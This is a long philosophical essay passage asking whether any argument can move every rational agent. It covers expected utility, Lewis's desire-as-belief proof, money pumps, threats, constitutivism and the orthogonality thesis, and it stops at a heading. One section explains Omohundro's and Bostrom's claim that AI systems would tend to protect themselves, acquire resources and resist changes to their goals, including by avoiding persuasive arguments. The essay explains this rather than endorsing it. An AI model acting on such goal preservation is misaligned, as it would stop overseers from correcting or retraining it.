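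The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the mistake is to assign probabilities by default. He would allow them only where background facts support them, which is why he criticises Laplace for applying his rule to sunrises. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly considers agents that treat some of their uncertainty as ignorance and assign it no single probability. Someone could also refuse to choose between Clara, Hugo and Mina, and say after five draws only that the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/7. But this range depends on which priors she admits. If she admitted every possible prior, the range would start at 0 to 1 and would not narrow even after a million draws.

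## Whether an argument can move every agent to act

Even if Clara, Hugo and Mina came to agree about every ball in the barrel, they might bet differently. One might need the money, and another might disapprove of gambling. As with the argument about 13 push-ups, agreeing about the facts needn't make anyone act. The standard theory of choice describes how beliefs and wants combine to produce an action, so we can use it to see which parts of a decision an argument can change.

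### Where an argument can enter a decision

*Expected utility theory* tells an agent to choose the option a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes option a, and the *utility* u(o) is a number representing how much the agent wants that outcome.

An argument can change the probabilities or reveal an option that the agent had overlooked, but it has no similar way to change the utilities. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) sets out a version of the formula in which new information changes an agent's beliefs but not her preferences among complete outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

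Suppose two neighbours, Nora and Otto, live beside a river. Otto hates hotels and worries about leaving his orchids. The numbers compare outcomes for each person separately, not Nora's feelings with Otto's.

| Outcome | Nora's utility | Otto's utility |
|---|---|---|
| At home, no flood | 100 | 100 |
| At home, flood | 0 | 0 |
| In a hotel | 90 | 60 |

At first both think that the chance of a flood is 1%, so staying at home has an expected utility of 99 for each of them, and they stay. An engineer then convinces them that a dam upstream is failing and that the chance is really 20%. Staying is now worth

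0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

to each. Nora leaves, because a hotel is worth 90 to her, but Otto stays. They accept the same evidence and neither has made a mistake.

Otto would leave if the chance of a flood were above 40%, so a stronger argument of the same kind might persuade him to leave. A friend could also persuade him by mentioning that her heated van has room for the orchids. If leaving with the orchids is worth 85 to him, he will go.

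Their neighbour Petra is a photographer who has waited years to film a flood from her own roof. She values being at home in a flood at 100, being at home without one at 60, and being in a hotel at 50. The engineer's argument raises her expected utility of staying from 60.4 to 68, so it gives her a stronger reason to stay. No probability of a flood would make her leave.

Now imagine an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes, so that each has the same utility k. Since the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to 1, every option has the expected utility

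Σ P(o | a) × k = k.

New probabilities and options don't change this, so no argument gives the agent a reason to do one thing rather than another, though it may still do something without a reason.

One could deny that this agent has a mind. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, says that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to behave in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. On this account, something that never wanted anything would have no beliefs either. But we can give the agent a single desire, such as to count the blades of grass in a certain park. It then has plenty of beliefs about grass and parks, and most arguments for doing anything else still won't move it.

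### Beliefs about what is good

An argument could change what people want if some beliefs were themselves motives. Suppose that, in a rational mind, wanting something were the same as believing it to be good. Proving that peace is good would then make every rational listener want peace.

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis considers an example that seems to support this idea. Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe appointing him would be good. Lewis's opponent concludes that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. He calls this desire "cold", since it lacks the enthusiasm you feel about Neiss, but says that cold desires can move people too.

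To test the opponent's view, Lewis expresses it as an equation. Let A be the proposition that the department appoints Meane, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that this would be good. V(A) is how much a rational agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for every proposition A,

V(A) = P(A°).

Lewis calculates V(A) by taking the different ways in which A might come true and averaging their values, weighted by their probabilities given A. The thesis then leads to a contradiction:

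1. The equation has to hold after the agent learns something as well as before. If she learns that A is true, her desire for A must become P(A° | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true.
2. Learning A does not change how much she wants A, because V(A) was already an average over only those cases in which A is true. Her desire is therefore still V(A), which equals P(A°).
3. It follows that P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, whether A is true must be independent of whether A would be good.
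4. This independence must survive everything else she might learn, but it doesn't.

To see why it doesn't, suppose you give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. A reliable colleague who has seen the minutes then tells you, "Either Meane got the job, or it would have been good if he had."

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane appointed, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane appointed, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
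| Meane not appointed, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane not appointed, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thesis implies that you should now want Meane's appointment to degree 2/3, but the first two steps imply that you should want it to degree 1/2. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, get the same result by having the agent learn that A and A° are not both true. P(A° | A) then drops to zero, while P(A°) stays above zero.

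Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that this simple proof comes from a sequel Lewis published in 1996. His 1988 proof reached the same conclusion with more complicated algebra, using evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Hájek and Pettit also point out that the gap between the two numbers can be large, so it wouldn't help to say that desire and belief are only nearly equal, or proportional.

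The contradiction arises whenever an agent gives all four combinations some probability. It doesn't arise if the agent has no doubts or doesn't care, the two cases named in the title of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995). Neither case is much help to someone who hopes to move people by argument.

If Lewis is right, a rational agent can become more confident that something would be good without wanting it more. Convincing every mind that peace is good would therefore not guarantee that they all wanted it equally. But his proof refutes only one precise claim about how desire and belief are connected. It leaves open whether beliefs about goodness ever motivate anyone, and his critics have proposed other connections.

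### Replacing Lewis's equation

Huw Price suggested in 1989 that an agent's desire for A should match the probability that A is good *given that A is true*:

V(A) = P(A° | A).

In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark, so there is no contradiction. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He was arguing against a more modest view, on which beliefs about goodness determine what each rational agent wants, but equally well-informed agents may want different things.

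Campbell thinks that equations like Price's can express the modest view too. He distinguishes two claims, which differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

- ∃G ∀x ∀A: Vₓ(A) = Pₓ(G | A). There is one good by which every rational agent x measures everything.
- ∀x ∃G ∀A: Vₓ(A) = Pₓ(G | A). Every rational agent has some good by which it measures everything, but different agents may have different ones.

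The hope that a single argument will move every rational agent depends on the first claim, which Campbell observes Lewis never tried to refute. The claim is consistent, but that doesn't show it is true, since it is also consistent to claim that every rational agent wants above all to own a canoe. We would need an independent reason to believe that Nora and Petra would have to want the same thing once they agreed about all the facts. Expected utility theory doesn't provide one, because it allows each to have her own utilities.

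Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek gave a different reply to Lewis in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). Lewis's V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. News that you have phoned the doctor is unwelcome, because people seldom phone when they are well, but phoning doesn't make you ill. Byrne and Hájek suggest instead measuring desire by what A would bring about.

Learning that A is true can then change how much you want A. Suppose that a call to the doctor is worth 10 if you are ill, costs you 1 if you are well, and matters to you in no other way. If you think that the chance you are ill is 10%, calling is worth

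0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1.

You then find a note in your handwriting that says you phoned this morning. You don't remember why, but you now think there is a 90% chance that you are ill, and by the same calculation the call is worth 8.9. This blocks the second step of Lewis's proof, which assumes that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged.

Williams doubts that this helps for long. He considers an agent who is certain about what would result from what, such as a woman who knows that she is ill and that a call would cure her. For her, the two ways of measuring desire give the same result. The desire-as-belief thesis is supposed to hold for every rational agent, including her, so the contradiction returns. Williams would rather question Lewis's assumption that a rational agent could learn anything, including odd mixtures of fact and value, without otherwise revising her views about what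 is good.

Bradley and List develop a similar doubt. The colleague's remark about Meane is one of these mixtures. If an agent's beliefs about plain facts are independent of her beliefs about what is good, learning plain facts never disturbs the match between desire and belief. If the two are not independent, it is no surprise that learning A changes how much she wants A. Their example is someone who is good at the high jump and bad at the 100 metres, so she hopes the high jump counts for more in judging athletes. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might hope the opposite.

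Hájek and Pettit propose that what "good" picks out depends partly on the judging agent's state of mind. When her beliefs change, A° becomes a different proposition, so Lewis's proof fails because it assumes that A° stays fixed. Lewis thought this reply was too easy, since nothing then makes A° the proposition that A is objectively good. Whether or not he was right, the proposal doesn't help somebody looking for a universal motive, because an argument that something is good in one agent's sense needn't interest another.

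In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) suggests the simplest repair, which is that a rational person's desire should match *expected* goodness. If a plan is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 2, she should want it to degree 6. This rule is consistent with decision theory, but because it is about what she *should* want, it moves only those who follow it.

### The dean and the three contracts

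Some philosophers think that decision theory provides arguments that bind every agent. They argue that anyone who breaks its rules can end up worse off by their own standards. The usual argument concerns *cyclic preferences*, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic whom a dean offers three contracts. She prefers A to B because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. She also prefers B to C, and C to A. She might have these preferences if C is less prestigious than B but pays slightly more. She would then ignore the small differences in salary between A and B and between B and C, but the larger difference between A and C would outweigh A's greater prestige.

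She starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange:

| Exchange | Contract she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

She paid for each trade because she preferred the new contract to the previous one, but she now has her original contract and $60 less. The dean can repeat this until she runs out of money. This is called a *money pump*.

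She could avoid it by refusing the first exchange if she sees that the exchanges will take her back to A, as the American philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on LessWrong, raises the related objection that real agents can remember their earlier trades. The questioner doubted that such unrealistic assumptions could show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, but wasn't defending the preferences themselves.

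Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that looking ahead doesn't always help. In this kind of pump, the dean announces all his offers in advance. The academic can pay $20 now to keep A for good. If she doesn't, he will offer her a free exchange of A for B, and if she refuses, a free exchange of A for C.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would take C at that point, because she prefers it to A. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between B now and C later, so she would take B. At the start, she is therefore choosing between A with $20 less and B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

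She can say no all three times if she follows a suitable policy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that agents can break the rules of expected utility theory without risking such losses. He focuses mainly on agents who have no preference between some options. They can protect themselves by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down.

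The same policy protects the academic. Having refused to pay $20 for A, she refuses B, because she likes it less than having A and $20 less. She then refuses C, because she likes it less than B. She keeps A and loses nothing. Defenders of money pumps object that a rational choice should depend only on the options still open. When the dean makes his last offer, B is no longer available and she prefers C to A, so on their view she should accept C. But if following that principle costs her $20, she has some reason to question it as well as her preferences.

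An agent might also not mind the loss. If the academic's enjoyment of each exchange is worth more than $20 to her, she has spent her $60 well. If she cares only about which contract she holds, and not about money, the dean hasn't taken anything she wants. He could demand something else instead, but it would have to be something she consistently prefers to keep. An agent whose preferences are cyclic about everything may have no such thing.

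Suppose the argument works and she decides to give up her cycle. She can do so by reversing any one of her three preferences, and the money pump gives her no reason to pick one over another. Nora, Otto and Petra have no cycles to give up, so they can accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether to leave home. At most, money pumps persuade agents to make their preferences consistent, and agents with consistent preferences can still want different things.

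### Means that suit almost any end

Arguments about means have wider appeal than arguments about ends. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis but makes a similar claim about intelligent agents in general, that some intermediate aims are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. Philosophers call these aims *convergent instrumental goals*.

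The reason is easy to see if we suppose that an agent either achieves its goal, which has a utility of 1, or fails, which has a utility of 0. A gift of £10,000 raises its chance of success from p to q. Accepting the gift then increases its expected utility by

(q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0) − (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = q − p.

The result doesn't depend on what the goal is. If the money raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, accepting it is worth 0.2 to a woman founding a hospice, a professional gambler or a machine that makes paperclips. The same argument for taking the money can therefore persuade all three.

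It won't persuade a hermit whose goal is to own nothing, because for him q is less than p. It also won't persuade someone who wants only that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, since money can't change that, or the agent that is indifferent to everything. Self-preservation has exceptions too. A man who cares only about his daughter's life may have no use for his own if he must die to save her.

A defender might restate the argument as "Do this, because it will help you get what you want." Almost every agent with goals would accept this when it is true. But "you" refers to a different listener each time, so the same words can give the gambler a reason to take the money and the hermit a reason to refuse it. Even agents who pursue the same means may not cooperate. If the argument convinces two farmers that a well would help them, they may fight over it.

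Omohundro and Bostrom also explain why an agent would usually resist an argument for replacing its final goals. Suppose Ingrid's final goal is for as many herons as possible to nest on a certain lake, and somebody offers her a course of study that would leave her caring only about otters. She expects 40 heron nests next year if she declines, but only five if she takes the course, because she would then spend her time on otters. She has to decide using the goal she has now, so she has reason to decline, even though she would be delighted with the otters afterwards.

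She will listen to an argument that otters are good for herons, because it concerns the means to her goal. But if she expects a certain argument to make her stop caring about herons, she has a reason to avoid hearing it. Such an argument might compel her in the dispositional sense, since it would change her mind if she heard it, and still have no effect because she avoids hearing it.

Some agents have reasons to change their final goals. Bennett imagines Lucrezia, who doesn't care about other people's welfare. She comes to believe that people who do care are more serene, have richer friendships and like themselves better, so she sets out to become one of them. If she succeeds, she will want other people to do well for its own sake. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others who can see what it wants. In both cases, the argument for the new goal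 relies on a goal the agent already has. Lucrezia's argument would not move somebody who already had all the serenity, friendship and self-regard she wanted.

### Offers that buy actions but not beliefs

An offer is an unusual kind of argument for action, because the speaker can make one of its premises true. If a neighbour tells Otto, "I'll pay you £500 to leave tonight," the conclusion is that he should leave, and the main premise is that leaving will bring him £500. The offer changes the probable outcomes of leaving, but not Otto's utilities.

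Offers can also be tailored to the listener. The neighbour might offer Otto money, Petra a helicopter flight over the flood, and the grass-counting agent an accurate map of its park. Anyone who wants something they don't yet have may be open to some offer, if they believe it and somebody can supply the thing. But it doesn't follow that one offer moves everybody. The indifferent agent accepts offers only by chance, if at all, and an agent that already has the best outcome it can conceive of can't gain by accepting.

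Bennett asks whether offers and threats could produce beliefs the way they produce actions. When he says, "If you raise your right arm I'll make it worth your while," you can raise it at once. But if he promises to reward you for believing it will be sunny tomorrow, it seems you can't simply start believing it, however much you want the reward.

Bennett sets aside two easy ways of inducing a belief. One is to provide evidence for it. If you think that Bennett would never threaten anyone, and he threatens to kick your shins unless you change your mind, you may well change it, but only because the threat is evidence that you were wrong. The other way is indirect. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in Christianity to keep pious company, read holy books and pray. You could pay somebody to do these things, but the payment would produce the belief only through those actions.

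Bennett suspects that nobody can be bribed directly into a belief, but he calls this a hunch, though not a particularly strong one, and admits he can't explain why it should be true. The English philosopher Bernard Williams had suggested that nobody could consciously regard something as their own belief, and so as true, while knowing they had acquired it at will. In reply, Bennett describes an imaginary community called Credam, whose members can acquire a belief at will and then forget having done so. Each member knows he sometimes does this, but never remembers having done it for a belief he still holds.

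Bennett's own explanation was that a belief is a disposition, and that a thing gains a new disposition only when its underlying state changes, as a material becomes fragile when its crystal structure is altered. To acquire a belief, a person would therefore have to aim at some other change first. Five of his friends independently found the flaw in this argument, which is that nobody can raise an arm without raising it at a particular speed and angle, so by the same reasoning nobody could simply raise an arm either.

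If his hunch is right, the difference matters for universal persuasion, even without an explanation. A rich enough speaker could pay many people to say that there are infinitely many primes, or to behave as if there were, but the money would give them no grounds for believing it. Bennett thinks the same is true of wanting things for their own sake. He can make you want to raise your arm by rewarding you for raising it, but not by rewarding you for wanting to.

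### Why it can pay to ignore threats

A threat is structured like an offer. An extortionist tells a shopkeeper to pay him £100 or he will smash her window, which would cost her £500. The argument is that she should pay because £100 is less than £500. If she believes him and thinks only about today, the argument seems unanswerable.

Whether he makes the threat depends on what he expects her to do. Suppose threatening her costs him £5 in time and risk, and smashing the window costs another £10.

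| What happens | Shopkeeper | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens and she pays | −£100 | +£95 |
| He threatens, she refuses and he smashes the window | −£500 | −£15 |
| He threatens, she refuses and he gives up | £0 | −£5 |
| He makes no threat | £0 | £0 |

If he knows that she pays when threatened, he will threaten her, and she will lose £100. If he knows that she always refuses, he does best not to threaten her, and she will lose nothing. So she is better off if the argument for paying wouldn't move her and he knows this.

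The policy has risks. A proportion q of extortionists may threaten her anyway, out of spite or because they haven't heard about her, and then smash the window. If every extortionist would threaten a shopkeeper who pays, her expected loss per extortionist is £100 if she pays and £500 × q if she refuses, so refusing is better only when q is less than 1/5. An extortionist can also have a policy of carrying out every threat, even when doing so leaves him worse off, and if both of them stick to their policies, she loses her window.

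What she should do is less clear when someone has already threatened her and will certainly carry out the threat. If paying would attract five more extortionists who would each collect £100, she would lose £600 in all, so refusing is cheaper. If nobody will ever threaten her again or hear what she did, paying saves her £400. Some philosophers conclude that refusing would then be irrational. Others think that she should judge whole policies rather than single acts, because being someone who would refuse even now kept the other extortionists away. On their view, a perfectly rational agent could understand the argument for paying, accept all its premises and still refuse.

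This reasoning doesn't justify ignoring warnings or rejecting offers. Like a threat, the engineer's warning about the dam describes something bad that will happen to people who don't act, but the river will rise whatever Nora's policy on warnings is. A shopkeeper who rejected offers as firmly as threats would have no customers.

Some cases are hard to classify. A man might ask for £10 a week to keep his dog from barking at night. If he already had the dog and would have to pay for a kennel, this is an offer, and his neighbours may do well to accept. If he bought the dog to charge for its silence, paying him will encourage others to do the same.

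## Moral arguments addressed to every rational agent

The engineer's warning about the dam moved Nora but not Petra, because they wanted different things. A moral argument that moved both of them, and the grass-counting agent too, would have to start from something all agents share. The forum reader who defended Kant in 2013 suggested looking at what acting itself requires. *Constitutivism* is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Ferrero (2009) explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that constitutivists must show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the nature of agency and that we can't help being agents.

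### From having a purpose to having rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from agency in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He doesn't assume any moral premise. He follows an agent who reasons from her own point of view, and argues that she would contradict herself if she refused to go on to the end. Suppose Vera is planting an orchard. According to Gewirth, she has to accept each of these statements in turn:

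1. I act for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good, at least in the sense that I think it worth acting for.
3. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
4. I therefore have a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

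Vera must then respect the freedom and well-being of everyone her actions affect.

Most critics reject the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. Gewirth defends it by arguing that if Vera denies that others ought to leave her alone, she has to grant that they may interfere with her. She then also has to accept that it is permissible for her to lose her freedom and well-being, which he thinks contradicts her belief that she must have them.

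The contradiction is real only if "must" and "may" refer to the same standard, and they don't seem to. Vera's "must" describes what her plans require, while "others may interfere" means they would do nothing wrong by interfering. Two shipwrecked sailors swimming towards the only life jacket can each think "I must have it" and fight for it without believing that the other ought to let go.

Alasdair MacIntyre made a related objection in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that people can claim rights only where there are socially established rules about them, and not every society has had such rules. In a society without them, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque where there is no money. Gewirth has able defenders, including Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book answering objections to the argument. But I think the sailors show that an agent can stop at the third statement without contradicting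 herself.

If Vera stops at the claim that she needs freedom, extending it to everyone else achieves little. She needs freedom because she is an agent, so she has to agree that all other agents need it too. But she can agree to this and still dig up her neighbour's land for her orchard.

### From being somebody to valuing everybody

Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher, starts from the fact that people can step back from their impulses. A dog that wants to chase a cat chases it, but a nurse who wants to go home early can ask whether her tiredness is a good enough reason to leave. Korsgaard developed the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and connected it with a theory of action in *Self-Constitution* (2009). In outline, it runs as follows:

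1. A reflective agent needs a principle for deciding which of her impulses to act on.
2. She gets such principles from her *practical identities*, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as nurse, mother or friend. By following them she makes her conflicting impulses into a single agent who can be the author of an action. Korsgaard calls this *self-constitution*.
3. She could give up any particular identity, but she can't give up needing some identity or other, because that need comes from her humanity, meaning her nature as a reflective creature.
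4. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity, on which they all depend.
5. Reasons are public and not private to each person, so she must value the humanity of others too.

Needing an identity may not mean valuing one's humanity. A nurse may think she should stay because her patients are in pain, and that their pain would matter however her own mind worked. Critics object most often to Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which nobody can keep entirely private. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, she thinks you can't hear his words as mere noise and that you acknowledge he has given you a reason to stop.

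An egoist can understand the stranger perfectly and still disagree with her. He grants that she has a reason to want the torment to end but doesn't share that reason, just as a chess player grants that her opponent has a reason to capture her queen without sharing it. Words can have public meanings even if the reasons they express favour different people.

G. A. Cohen, in a commentary published with Korsgaard's 1996 lectures, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his impulses, resists the temptation to let a victim go, and would feel that he had betrayed himself if he gave in. The second step of Korsgaard's argument seems to imply that he has a real obligation to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that the obligation is in a sense real, but replied that the Mafioso has a deeper obligation to give up the role, because his code conflicts with the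 value of humanity on which it depends. Her reply works only if the last two steps of her argument are sound.

Ferrero reports the more general worry that agency involves too little to yield any substantive moral principles. An agent that counts blades of grass can make plans, weigh reasons and leave one patch of lawn for a better one. If that is enough for agency, it is hard to see how agency could require kindness.

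### The shmagent

Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that even if one of these derivations succeeded, and nobody could be an agent without being committed to morality, morality still wouldn't have the authority constitutivists want. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is essential to agency. In a speech that Ferrero quotes, the shmagent replies to Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" It is happy to perform *shmactions*, which are like actions but lack that aim.

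The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules don't provide that reason. A child who ignores them and gallops the knights round the board isn't playing chess, but that is no criticism of the child. Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason would have to come from somewhere other than agency.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, nursing and planting orchards are all ways of acting, and so is giving any of them up. It is also *closed* under reflection. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether chess is worth her time, but someone who considers whether agency is worthwhile is still exercising it, because she is weighing reasons for action.

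People can stop being agents by falling asleep or killing themselves. But a man deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is still asking whether he has good enough reason to, and if he decides he does, he takes the means to his end. The shmagent, by contrast, claims to be indifferent to reasons. Ferrero argues that if it sincerely joins the discussion and demands a reason, it is already doing what it claims not to care about. If it doesn't join in, nobody has made an objection that needs an answer.

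Ferrero also points out that Enoch's objection would lead to an infinite regress. If we had to choose between agency and shmagency from some wider standpoint, there could be beings who didn't care about that standpoint's standards either, and so on. No activity could then be the source of an unconditional norm.

In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch replied to his critics that the challenge doesn't require a shmagent to raise it, because an agent can raise it about herself. He also argued that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give you a reason to meet its standards. If guards force a prisoner to play chess every day for the rest of his life, it doesn't follow that he has any reason to try to win.

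A constitutivist can say that the prisoner is a poor comparison, because he can judge chess by other standards, while nobody can judge agency from outside. That seems right, but it shows only that we have no alternative to agency's standards. Ferrero himself allows that someone who reflects on agency by those standards might not find a justification for it.

Other constitutivists think their view doesn't require a reason to be an agent. Silverstein denies that agency must validate itself for its norm to have authority. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man with a broken leg has a reason to see a doctor, though he had no reason to break his leg. But he has that reason because his leg hurts and he wants to walk again.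 A constitutivist still has to explain what about agency gives agents reasons, and whether those reasons are moral.

Even a complete answer to Enoch would establish only a commitment, and an agent can ignore its commitments. An argument about what acting requires also doesn't apply to minds that don't act. Ferrero mentions the philosopher Galen Strawson's *weather-watchers*, imaginary creatures that are rooted to the ground and have thoughts and feelings about the weather but no disposition to do anything about it. They count as minds because they have beliefs.

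### What people would want after perfect reflection

One could also ask what each agent would want after thinking everything through, instead of analysing agency. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. This version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making its desires coherent.

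The fully rational version of you is an adviser, and you shouldn't always do what it would do. In an example that goes back to Gary Watson, a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But a fully rational adviser who knew how angry he was would want him to stay away.

Smith adds that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Otherwise there would be only reasons *for me* and reasons *for you*, and he thinks that isn't what we mean by "reasons". He doesn't claim to have proved that fully rational people would agree, but he is optimistic because argument has helped settle some moral disagreements, such as the one over slavery.

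Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt that moral arguments can give every rational agent a reason to act. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that you have a reason to do something only if you could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motives you already have. He counted loyalties, habits of feeling and personal projects among these motives, as well as desires. On his account, sound deliberation also corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin.

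Williams took another example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family are wrong to say he has a reason if nothing in him could lead him to want to join, though they might truthfully say that they want him to join. Similarly, in his view, we can call a man who is vicious to his wife cruel and selfish, but if no deliberation could make him care, he isn't overlooking a reason he has to treat her better.

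Korsgaard pointed out that Williams's test doesn't settle how much reasons vary from person to person. If sound deliberation led to the same moral motive from every starting point, everyone would have moral reasons even by that test. Smith's view relies on something like this being true. Williams, however, thought that the outcome of deliberation depends on its starting point.

A toy model shows that thinking well doesn't guarantee agreement. Let w be the weight someone gives to a stranger's interests compared with her own, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal). Suppose that each round of reflection makes her attitudes more coherent by strengthening the tendency that already dominates, according to the rule

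new w = 3w² − 2w³.

Someone who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, then 0.28, and approaches complete selfishness, while someone who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, then 0.72, and approaches complete impartiality. Both become more coherent, but they end up further apart. Other rules would bring them together, so the model doesn't refute Smith, but he needs a reason to think that reflection follows one of those rules. If he counted people as fully rational only once they agreed, convergence would be true by definition.

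### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought some desires are irrational however well they fit together. His most famous example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares in the normal way about pleasure and pain, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a dreadful operation next Tuesday over a slightly uncomfortable one on Wednesday, even though he suffers as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He knows that the operation will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention.

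This man's preferences conflict. On Monday he would pay a clinic £5 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, with the surgeon ready, he would pay £50 to move it back. He would then have his original appointment and £55 less. But he could foresee this and book an appointment that he can't change. The conflict is also between what he wants on different days, as it is for the many people who set an early alarm in the evening and regret it in the morning.

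In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), the American philosopher Sharon Street argues that a man could coherently be indifferent to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. She calls people like him *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Another example is Allan Gibbard's imagined version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose beliefs and desires contain no mistake or inconsistency. Street thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it starts with. On her view, if the man is still indifferent to future Tuesdays after perfect reflection, he has no reason to avoid a painful operation on one.

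She recognises that this sounds absurd, but thinks this is largely because we struggle to imagine him properly. Real people who claimed to be indifferent to next Tuesday's pain would almost certainly be confused or pretending. We have to imagine a creature very unlike ourselves, and she argues that once we do, its lack of concern no longer looks like an error.

Parfit and Street agree that a man could be indifferent to his own pain on future Tuesdays, but disagree about whether he would be making a mistake. Parfit's example would lose its point if such a man were impossible. If he is possible and already knows every relevant fact, reminding him that Tuesday is just another day won't change his plans.

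### Any level of intelligence with almost any goal

The orthogonality thesis extends this thought from eccentric people to minds in general. Its weak form, which is close to Bostrom's, is that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any final goal. The usual example is a *paperclip maximiser*, a machine whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as the goal of never learning anything, since an agent with that goal would not stay intelligent for long.

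In the strong form, which Yudkowsky also formulated, such an agent needn't be any harder to design than its goal makes it. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restates this in terms of the length of programs in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. If K stands for the length of the shortest program for something, the strong form implies roughly that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant.

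One could then replace the goal without redesigning the rest.

We can't infer from either form which goals real machines will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often defend only the claim that hostile machines are possible, then write as though they had shown that such machines are likely. This is a fair criticism of some arguments, but whether an argument could compel every possible mind depends on the weaker claim, that such machines are possible.

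The orthogonality thesis is also different from the claim that no argument persuades every mind. If every possible mind accepted Euclid's proof, there would be a universally compelling argument, but those minds could still want anything. If all highly intelligent minds loved justice and some stupid ones didn't, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but there might still be no argument for justice that persuaded the stupid ones.

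The weak thesis bears on moral arguments once we add the premise that hearing such an argument doesn't change an agent's final goal. If the thesis is true, there could be a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips. With the added premise, this agent could hear any argument for kindness and still be kind only when kindness produces paperclips. The premise is plausible because the agent would have a reason to preserve its goal, but the thesis doesn't guarantee it, since a clever agent might lose its goal by accident.

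### A machine that knows murder is wrong

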